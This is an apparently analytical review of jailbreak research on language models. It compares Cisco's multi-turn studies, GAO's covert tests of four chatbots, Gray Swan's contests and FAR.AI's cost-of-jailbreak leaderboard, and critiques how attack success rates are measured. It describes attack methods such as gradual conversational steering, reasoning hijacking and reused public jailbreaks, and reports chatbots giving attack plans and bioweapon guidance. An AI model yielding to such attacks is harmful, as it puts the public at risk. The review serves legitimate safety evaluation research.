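To tell a real change from chance, one needs a margin of error for the difference between two rates. If the older model has success rate *p*₁, the newer one has *p*₂, and each faced *n* independent attacks, the 95% margin is approximately:

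± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

Choosing *n* is difficult because each model faced about 466 attacks from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. The table gives the margin for both values.

| Older model | Newer model | Change | Margin with *n* = 466 attacks | Margin with *n* = 97 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
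| Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) | +5.0 pp | ± 4.4 pp | ± 9.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.97%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.36%) | +0.4 pp | ± 4.3 pp | ± 9.5 pp |
| GPT-5.2 (23.50%) | GPT-5.4 (24.68%) | +1.2 pp | ± 5.5 pp | ± 12.0 pp |
| Nova Lite (28.87%) | Nova 2 Lite (7.89%) | −21.0 pp | ± 4.8 pp | ± 10.5 pp |

Attacks succeed slightly more often against three of the four newer models than against their predecessors. Only the Opus difference could be more than noise, and only if the attacks were independent. In that case, the difference of 5.0 points just exceeds the 4.4-point margin of error. If each conversation counts once, the margin is 9.6 points, and the difference falls well inside it.

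Counting each conversation once is the most pessimistic approach, because it assumes that all the attacks in a conversation have the same outcome. The truth is presumably somewhere between that and full independence. With an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 3.8*ρ*. A correlation of 0.08 would make the margin of error as large as the Opus difference. That is a low threshold, especially if the attacks in a conversation share a topic, since some topics were much easier than others.

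However, if both Opus models faced the same topics, some of the luck in topic selection cancels out, and the comparison is more precise than the formula implies. Without results for individual conversations, it is hard to say more than that Opus 4.6 may be a little worse than Opus 4.5.

The flat results for the Sonnet and GPT pairs are only weak evidence that nothing changed, because the test was so small. With the wider margin, the Sonnet figures are compatible with a true improvement of about nine percentage points, which would remove most of Sonnet 4.5's 13% rate. Each pair also covers only a small step in version number, so a developer could make large progress over several years even if most single steps were too small for this test to detect.

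Amazon's pair is the clear exception. Its rate fell from 28.87% to 7.89%, a drop far larger than either margin, which moved Amazon's model from the middle of the table to the bottom. Whatever Amazon changed, a developer can evidently make a model much harder to break in conversation from one version to the next, although Nova 2 Lite still failed about a third of the single-turn prompts.

Cisco's flat results for Claude agree with Anthropic's own tests of later models, which showed no clear improvement in the bare models from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1. The agreement carries some weight because the two companies used different attackers and scored different things. Cisco's study can't settle the question for OpenAI because it ends at GPT-5.4, several releases before GPT-6 Astra, the model for which OpenAI reports multi-turn gains.

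### The leaderboard as a longer series

Four pairs are weak evidence for a claim about generations. Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard could provide much stronger evidence. It lists multi-turn results for more than 100 models, including 17 versions of Claude from Claude 3 to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. It has no entry for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The leaderboard's main ranking doesn't isolate multi-turn resistance, because Cisco gives it the same weight as single-turn resistance. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that Anthropic held eight of the top ten places when the leaderboard went live on 23 March 2026. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came first, presumably ahead of the older Claude models also on the leaderboard. That hints at progress up to the 4.5 models, but it may come from better handling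 of single messages.

*Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, engineer Shvartsman's commentary on the launch, gives multi-turn resistance scores of 88.8 for Opus 4.5 and 75.3 for GPT-5.4, which correspond to attack success rates of 11.2% and 24.7%. The May study reports the same two figures to within rounding. The leaderboard and the study therefore appear to share their data, so neither can serve as an independent check on the other.

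Cisco also plans to refine its methodology as it adds models, so leaderboard scores from early 2026 and later that year may not come from the same test. It warns that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers cannot switch off. If only one of two compared models ran behind such a filter, attacks the filter blocked would be counted as that model's own resistance.

### Open-weight models

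The highest jailbreak success rates come from open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco ran automated attacks on eight of them, with 1,024 single-turn prompts per model and a separate set of multi-turn attacks. One language model played the attacker and another judged the replies.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
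| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average success rate rose from 13.11% for single messages to 64.21% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. They also warn that the judge may have produced false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test may give different results.

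They suggest that Gemma did best because Google puts more emphasis on safety. That may be part of the explanation, but Gemma 3 1B also has only a billion parameters, and a model that small may fail to give harmful help because it can't follow a complicated conversation. A larger version of Gemma 3 did much worse in another test a month later.

Young's *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) retested TEMPEST, an automated attack that runs several conversations in parallel, abandons the unpromising ones and changes strategy according to how the model resists. Its inventors had reported success rates of 97% against GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 100% against GPT-3.5. Young wanted to know whether it still worked on models released about eight months later.

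Young tested ten open-weight models from eight developers on the same 100 harmful requests, so the 1,000 behaviours in the paper's abstract are pairings of model and request. For each request, Young ran up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

Attackers succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six of the models: Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Large 3, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Cogito 2.1. Success rates were lower against the other four, at 78% for GPT-OSS 20B, 73% for GPT-OSS 120B, 55% for MiniMax M2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The experiment took two weeks and cost about $2,400.

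This is good evidence that an attack can still work on models newer than the ones it was designed for, at least among open-weight models. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because the attacker needed few turns against the weakest models. The attack succeeded against Mistral Large 3 on the first message every time, and it took an average of four turns or fewer against each of the six weakest models.

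The judging is another weak point. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, scored the replies and was also one of the ten targets. In a sample of 500 conversations, a separate safety classifier agreed with its verdict 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek judged 74 replies harmful that the classifier did not, and the reverse happened with 32. Young regards this tendency as conservative, but overcounting successes makes the models look weaker than they are. The net excess is 42 replies, or about 8 points, which is too small to explain a 99% attack success rate.

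Young reports success rates of 78% against GPT-OSS 20B and 99% against DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 39.66% and 79.65% in Cisco's study. The difference is unsurprising because Young counted a request as broken if any of several conversations succeeded, while Cisco counted individual attacks. A 2024 result from one team therefore can't be compared with a 2026 result from another to show a trend.

Young's results for Kimi K2 resemble Cisco's for Grok. Attacks succeeded on 97% of requests to the standard model and 42% to the reasoning version. Young treats the pair as a controlled comparison, although Moonshot released them as separate models and may have trained them differently. Two teams with different attackers have found that reasoning roughly halves the success rate. But this protection may depend on the type of attack. Young also cites H-CoT, an attack that cut refusals from 98% to below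 2% by hijacking a model's visible reasoning.

The resistant models also took more queries to attack. TEMPEST needed 893 queries to succeed on all 100 requests against Mistral Large 3, and over 24,000 to succeed on 78 against GPT-OSS 20B. A success rate alone shows neither this difference nor differences in how long experts take to jailbreak a model.

### Covert government tests of four chatbots

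The studies above mostly tested models without the filters that a finished product has, which leaves open whether real chatbots do better. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November 2026, describes the tests.

GAO used two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an electrical grid attack intended to cause economic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one scenario. It identified them in the results only as A to D.

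All four chatbots produced an attack plan, including targets and methods, in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO bypassed them with common techniques. GAO then checked that the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months GAO would have expected.

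These tests are stronger evidence for the claim that every model can be broken than a high success rate on a model without added defences. They were run on real products with their defences on, GAO mentions no special access for the testers, and people checked the substance of the answers.

GAO's results don't show how jailbreak difficulty has changed over time. GAO tested each platform on one scenario, and its summary gives neither a success rate nor the number of turns. The test shows that someone with hours to spare and some knowledge of jailbreaks could succeed in spring 2026, but a similar team might have needed 20 minutes in 2024, or might need a week now. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The companies told GAO in general terms that they would keep improving safety.

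Cisco's researchers also reported getting information about biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects, from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. This account comes from The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story. The success rate of up to 88% in the article's headline comes from the 15-model study and covers every topic in it, not just biological weapons.

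According to The Next Web, OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The same general approach still worked for Cisco in 2026. The article doesn't report how often it worked in either year or how useful the answers were, so it is evidence that the weakness has persisted but doesn't show whether it has shrunk.

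### Objections to Cisco's evidence

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Cisco, which sells protection against the weaknesses it reports. Its product AI Defense includes automated attacks for testing customers' systems and guardrails for protecting them. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product would use Anthropic's model to devise attacks. Chang is also an author of both Cisco studies. The 2025 study lists "the value of professional AI security solutions" among the things it is meant to show.

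A security vendor benefits if every model looks vulnerable, which is a good reason to distrust its framing. For example, one study uses the word "collapse" in its subtitle, although jailbreaks succeeded less than 17% of the time against eight of the 15 models. There is less reason to distrust the comparison between older and newer models, because a vendor gains little by making Opus 4.6 look worse than Opus 4.5.

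Researchers without Cisco's stake have also found that low first-message success rates can mislead. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set automated attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios, with models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so this measures the attacker's learning and not the effect of a conversation on the model. Still, the final rates are of the same order as Cisco's for Claude and GPT.

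A second complaint is that Cisco chose its prompts to be hard. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they mixed broad coverage with prompts that had high success rates, and that their figures don't estimate how often real-world misuse happens. Choosing prompts this way raises the measured success rate for every model, but it may also bias the trend against Cisco's thesis. If the hard prompts were chosen because they worked on older models, they would make newer models look safer by comparison, as OpenAI's fixed prompts did, and success rates that stayed flat would be slightly more worrying. This effect is probably smaller in Cisco's tests, because the attacker adapts during the conversation.

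Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing dataset and did not rejudge the replies. Their study defers to Cisco's wider methodology on the mix of human and automated review, and they advise against treating a success rate as a true rate of harm. A lenient judge could hardly explain a success rate of 88%, but it could account for much of a rate of 8% or 12%, which would weaken the claim that every model fails.

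The strongest reservation is that Cisco's May study tested models without system prompts or content filters, which is not how most people use them. Anthropic's tests with and without a system prompt showed how much difference one can make. Cisco and the developers could therefore both be right if most of the improvement is in the systems around the models. GAO's tests show that those systems could still be bypassed in spring 2026, but not whether they had become harder to bypass.

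Cisco's recommendation fits this reading: companies must put their defences outside the model, because no base model in its tests was safe under repeated attack. Cisco sells such defences, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also been putting defences outside their models.

The data don't support everything the word "structural" implies. There is good evidence that the weakness is structural in the limited sense that no model has reached a jailbreak success rate of zero. But if the word means that developers can't train the weakness away, it is hard to explain the fall from 28.87% to 7.89% between two Amazon models, or the gap between Grok and Claude. Chang's own claim, as The Next Web reports it, is that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. That claim is more defensible but nearly impossible to refute, because any model that survives a test may not have met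 a persistent enough user.

FAR.AI's tests are some evidence against the claim that every model fails, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless starts from the premise that every frontier model can be broken at some price, and sets out to find that price. In Cisco's May study, attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and FAR.AI found their successors still cheap to break.

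## The view that developers are moving apart

An average across developers can stay flat while some improve quickly and others barely improve. Some observers therefore think each developer has its own trend rather than sharing a single one. That would explain how OpenAI measured large gains in the same year that Cisco found multi-turn jailbreak success rates from 8% to 88%.

On this view, developers differ widely in how well they protect their models, and the differences are growing. The evidence that the gap is wide is strong, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker, because showing growth requires at least two measurements of the same developers, taken some time apart with the same test.

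### Gray Swan's tracker and contests

Comparing developers fairly requires running the same attacks on all their models. The newest attempt to do this is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run both on 54 models, using single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

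The table gives the main result, the chance that a model breaks in one attempt, for three models from mid-November. This counts both kinds of attack together. The last two columns give the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts, assuming that attempts are independent and requests are equally hard.

| Model | Developer | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
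|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

On a single attempt, Google's model is about four times as likely as Astra to be jailbroken on chemical requests and about twice as likely on biological ones. OpenAI's two models are closer to each other than either is to Google's, as we would expect if the developer matters more than the model.

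The gap looks smaller for a persistent attacker. After 50 attempts, the fourfold difference on chemical requests shrinks to less than twofold, because Gemini's rate can't go above 100%. The figures are rough, but the gap narrows with any rates of this size.

GAO's covert tests, in which all four chatbots produced attack plans within 12 hours, are consistent with this, but they can't show that the four were equally easy to jailbreak. According to Bot Mutiny, the tests used a bombing scenario on two platforms and a power grid scenario on the other two, and an upper limit of 12 hours could hide a tenfold difference in effort.

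Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A developer that buys these may learn which attacks to prepare for, and its public scores could then improve more than its general resistance. Gray Swan is also building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still came last in Gray Swan's latest public contest, so the partnership evidently didn't secure it a good result.

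In that contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, members of the public attacked models without knowing which was which. Gray Swan had relaunched its contest platform a month earlier with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Of the 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. This 38-fold difference exaggerates the typical gap between developers because it compares only the best and worst models.

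Beneath the contest, Gray Swan displays larger totals of 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. These totals cover 26 models, two more than the contest's chart. They may describe the same contest with two models left off the chart, but Gray Swan doesn't label them, so 2.8% may not be the contest's average. The totals also count every user message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in a break counts as one success in ten attempts. This makes the success rate look low for attacks that need a long build-up.

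The contests are useful for comparing models that took part together, but much less useful for comparing years. In a spring 2025 contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. The later rate of 2.8% is modestly lower, but the two contests used different requests. The spring 2025 contest targeted 44 harmful behaviours by AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In another contest, Gray Swan required each exploit to work in every test case, yet about 7% of submissions succeeded, possibly because contestants submit only attacks that they already expect to work.

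### FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI expresses the gap between developers in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain how the organisation produced the rankings it announced in July.

The team prepared 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. The team then assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by one experienced attacker.

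Each combination went through up to three rounds for each model and area. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then half of 24 others, and finally at least 75% of all 72. A combination that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
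|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and nearly half did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's weakest area was cyber, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking it at $24. The expert and the random search found the same weak points, so the result doesn't depend on one person's preferred techniques.

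The costs in the last column were calculated in two ways. For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI estimated an average from jailbreaks it had found. For Claude and GPT it had found none, so it calculated the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. That minimum depends partly on how many attacks were tested. As a rough guide, if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Testing 10,000 attacks without a success would lower that limit to 0.03% and raise the minimum cost, even if the model hadn't changed. The hundredfold spread is therefore a lower bound on this gap, and a higher minimum in a later edition wouldn't by itself mean that the gap had grown.

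FAR.AI used static attacks, so it did not test adaptive conversation. Some combinations include a second message after the model's reply, but the text of that message is fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from a model's responses because running them at this scale would cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The gap may therefore be smaller for an adaptive attacker than the table shows.

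A model with no universal jailbreak may also have given many harmful replies, because a technique that worked on 70% of the requests in an area would not count as universal. Three automated judges had to agree on each success. When Timm and colleagues compared the verdicts with 600 human labels, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was similar for Grok and Gemini, but it is harder to estimate for the Claude and GPT models in the sample, which had rarely been jailbroken in earlier runs. Even so, errors of this size could hardly produce a difference of 385 to zero.

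Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic put its classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced multilayered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI tested every model through its developer's own interface, where such filters can run, so it compared the protection around each product as well as the model's trained refusals. This makes the results easier to reconcile with Anthropic's system cards, in which the Claude models on their own hardly improved.

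### Open-weight models that refuse only direct requests

The leaderboard covers no open-weight models, but FAR.AI has tested two prominent Chinese ones separately. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three different attacks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area and kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

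One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model every time. Struppek and colleagues estimate that using it takes about 15 minutes.

This is unusually direct evidence about successive generations, because it follows one attack from a model to its replacement. DeepSeek either didn't try to fix a publicly known flaw or tried and failed. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, so the company could have blocked the jailbreak there without retraining the model. OpenAI, by contrast, reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra to check whether its fixes worked.

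FAR.AI found much the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro that November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and, in their best result, on 99.4% of requests that used an attack. The attack worked in every area they tested.

The previous model, Kimi K3, also had weak safeguards in at least one area. A US and UK government evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, found that they allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. That evaluation mainly measured hacking ability, so the two Kimi results can't show whether the safeguards improved between versions.

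Tests that use only direct requests would miss most of this gap. In 2025, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one attack technique raised that to 86.0%. A year later, even DeepSeek and Kimi refused almost every direct request in FAR.AI's tests. The requests and models differed, so the fall in direct-request success may be smaller than it looks. Still, weaker developers seem to have caught up on refusing direct requests, which is easy to check, while their models remain easy to jailbreak.

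### Differences within a single developer

Even a separate trend for each developer may be too coarse. The UK AI Security Institute found that protection varies with the type of request and the form of access as well as with the provider. A company may guard heavily against harmful biology requests but only lightly against fraud requests, or it may put filters around its own chat service and release another model for anyone to download. Its overall trend then depends on which requests and products a tester includes.

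The institute says it doesn't aim to compare particular models or developers, and its report covers systems released up to October 2025. Its published results therefore can't show whether the same providers stayed ahead. The institute also doesn't name the two systems behind its 40-fold difference in expert effort, so some of that difference may be a gap between providers.

Google's results in Gray Swan's tests show how much the type of attack can matter. Gemini 4 Neon was jailbroken more often than OpenAI's models on chemical and biological requests, but according to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. These mixed results suggest that work on one problem doesn't automatically carry over to the other, though a developer's general attention to security ought to help with both.

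Grok's resistance to jailbreaks changed unevenly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more on Grok 4.5 overall. A tester who looked only at biology would conclude that xAI was catching up and miss the lack of progress on cyber and chemical weapons.

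### Whether the gap is growing

The answer partly depends on how one measures a gap. Let *p*ₛ be the break rate per attempt for a strongly protected model and *p*ᵥ the rate for a vulnerable one. The gap can be the difference between them or their ratio:

*D* = *p*ᵥ − *p*ₛ

*R* = *p*ᵥ / *p*ₛ

Suppose the stronger developer cuts its jailbreak success rate from 10% to 1%, while the weaker one goes from 50% to 20%. The developers seem to be converging if we compare the difference between their rates, which shrinks from 40 percentage points to 19, but moving apart if we compare the ratio, which grows from 5 to 20.

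Both descriptions are correct. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed. In the example, that average rises from 10 to 100 for the stronger model and from 2 to 5 for the weaker one. The ratio therefore better describes how much harder an attacker has to work, while the difference better describes how many extra harmful replies result from a fixed number of attacks.

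This can also happen with real figures. In Microsoft's 2024 tests, the automated Crescendo attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, a difference of 26 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. In Gray Swan's chemical tests of November 2026, the difference between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is about 4 points and the ratio is about 4. OpenAI and Google have therefore moved apart when measured by ratio, but much closer together when measured by difference.

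Neither conclusion is reliable, because the attacks, requests and judges all changed between the two tests. A change in difficulty alone could explain the larger ratio. Strong attacks push the success rate against every model towards 100% and the ratio between developers towards 1, as the calculation for 50 attempts showed. If Gray Swan's single attempts are weaker than a ten-round Crescendo run, the ratio would tend to be larger even if neither developer's models had changed.

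FAR.AI comes closer to a proper test, because it attacked both a current model and its predecessor from three developers. It found no universal jailbreaks for either Claude model (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) or either GPT model (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), while Grok 4.5 was mostly no better than Grok 4.3. A wide gap persisted from one version to the next, but these results can't show whether it grew. A developer that scores zero twice may have improved a great deal or not at all, and FAR.AI tested the two sets of models only two weeks apart.

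Comparisons over a longer period give more support to the claim that the gap between developers has grown. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, by FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. FAR.AI had worked with OpenAI to improve those safeguards, so it had a stake in the result. Timm and colleagues write that, in tests by FAR.AI and others, the defences of the best-protected models have become much more robust than those of their early predecessors. If the leading developers improved that much while DeepSeek left a public jailbreak unfixed and Grok remained vulnerable to hundreds of attacks, the gap between at least some developers must have widened.

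That argument is plausible, but it combines separate observations. None of the studies behind it ran the same test on both groups at the beginning and the end. The gap was also very wide to start with. The ten-model test from 2025 found success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model, so the difference in percentage points had almost no room to grow. Some of that difference may come from comparing a flagship with a small, cheap model rather than from the companies themselves.

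The ranking of developers has been more consistent across tests than any measurement of the gap between them. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's in Cisco's multi-turn tests, FAR.AI's static tests and Gray Swan's mixed tests. Rankings are safer to compare across tests than jailbreak success rates, because a harder test raises the rate for every model but often doesn't change the order. The agreement suggests that protection depends on lasting differences in how companies work. But the order could stay the same whether the gap is growing, shrinking or constant.

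Companies that start behind can catch up, at least on some tests. Amazon did so in Cisco's multi-turn tests with a single new version, and xAI removed the biological jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found. Google's position is harder to judge because its results have no common scale. FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro by random search in the summer, and about 6% of Gray Swan's attempts against Gemini 4 Neon succeeded in November.

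FAR.AI expects that the lagging developers could close the gap if they chose to. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already run defences against each class. The leaders needed more than a year to build their defences, though a company that copies published methods may need less time. DeepSeek can catch up only by releasing a more resistant successor to V4-Pro, because the copies people have already downloaded will stay as easy to jailbreak as they were in May.

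## The view that published success rates do not form a trend

Rankings of developers carry over from one test to another better than success rates do. Some researchers go further and argue that success rates from different tests can't form a trend at all, because they measure different things. If they are right, comparing a figure from 2024 with one from a different test in 2026 can't show whether models are improving, standing still or diverging.

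*EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, discusses Crescendo and later adaptive multi-turn attacks but does not compare their published success rates, because the experimenters used different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Models may still have become harder to jailbreak, but on this view a trend line through the published rates cannot show whether they have.

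### What a fair comparison requires

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an unknown quantity, calculated from a sample. The tester defines that quantity by specifying what counts as a success, which population of forbidden requests the sample represents, and what resources and information the attacker has.

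Suppose *P* is a random request from that population. Two of the quantities that researchers commonly estimate are:

α₁ = the probability that a single reply to *P* is a success

α_K = the probability that at least one of *K* replies to *P* is a success

Papers call both quantities the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The quantities being estimated must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each published rate must be a good estimate of its own quantity (measurement validity). They liken a failure of the first condition to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would narrow the margins of error, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

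*EvalSafetyGap* offers a more practical checklist. A safety test should specify:

- what counts as harmful
- what the attacker can see and change
- how many attempts the attacker gets and when the test stops
- how the judge scores refusals and partial help
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
- the exact system tested, including its version, system prompt, sampling settings and tools

The fifth item is there because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the others.

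Stating all six conditions makes an unfair comparison easier to spot but doesn't make it fair. Chouldechova and colleagues think two tests can differ and still be compared fairly. For example, a tester measuring toxic language in Canada would need different procedures for English and French but the same definition of toxicity. Similarly, an attacker that adapts to each model sends different messages to each one, which may measure resistance better than a fixed list would.

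### How the tests differ

**Unit counted.** Cisco's success rate of 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 is a share of attacks, and Conley and Chang report an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation across all their models. Counting conversations would give a different rate from the same data. If every attack succeeded independently with that probability, the share of conversations containing at least one success would be:

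1 − (1 − 0.1116)⁴·⁸ ≈ 43%

This is only an illustration, because successes probably cluster in conversations on easier topics. If all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, the share of conversations with at least one success would be about 11%. If no conversation contained more than one success, it would be about 54%. The published rate is compatible with any share between these two.

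**Number of attempts.** Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that compared two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. One attack, which samples many replies under different settings, had a success rate of 89%. The other, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. But the first attack had 392 tries per request, while the second had one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

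They then took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times, without any attack, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with its replies set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with a similar number of tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of an elaborate method's score may come from repetition.

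In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result at an ordinary randomness setting. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to the same small model. With one reply per request, a model judge classified none as successful. With 100 replies per request, it classified at least one reply as successful for half of the requests, while an informal manual check gave 42%.

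They also showed that the number of attempts can change which attack looks best. On another small model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that wraps it in fiction. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies, and the fiction attack only one. When both were limited to five replies, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

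These experiments used small, old models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat theirs to measure chance variation. Even so, the gap between the two attacks on Vicuna changed by 82 percentage points, while the largest change between a model and its successor in Cisco's study was 21 points.

**Turn limit and stopping rule.** Young allowed five turns per conversation, the automated Crescendo attack had up to ten rounds, and the human attackers hired in 2024 had half an hour each. Stopping rules also vary, and they can change the measured success rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose half the requests on a list succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half never succeed. If the tester tries every request ten times, the success rate per attempt is 25%. If the tester moves on after the first success, the requests that can succeed take only about two attempts each while the others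 still take ten, so the rate per attempt falls to about 8%.

Some of the requests that jailbreak tests count as harmful are barely so. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten requests about political activities from the comparison of 17 methods and checked them against OpenAI's policy at the time. For one request, an answer would clearly have broken the policy; seven were borderline and two were fine. Many asked only whether the model could do something and didn't ask it to do so.

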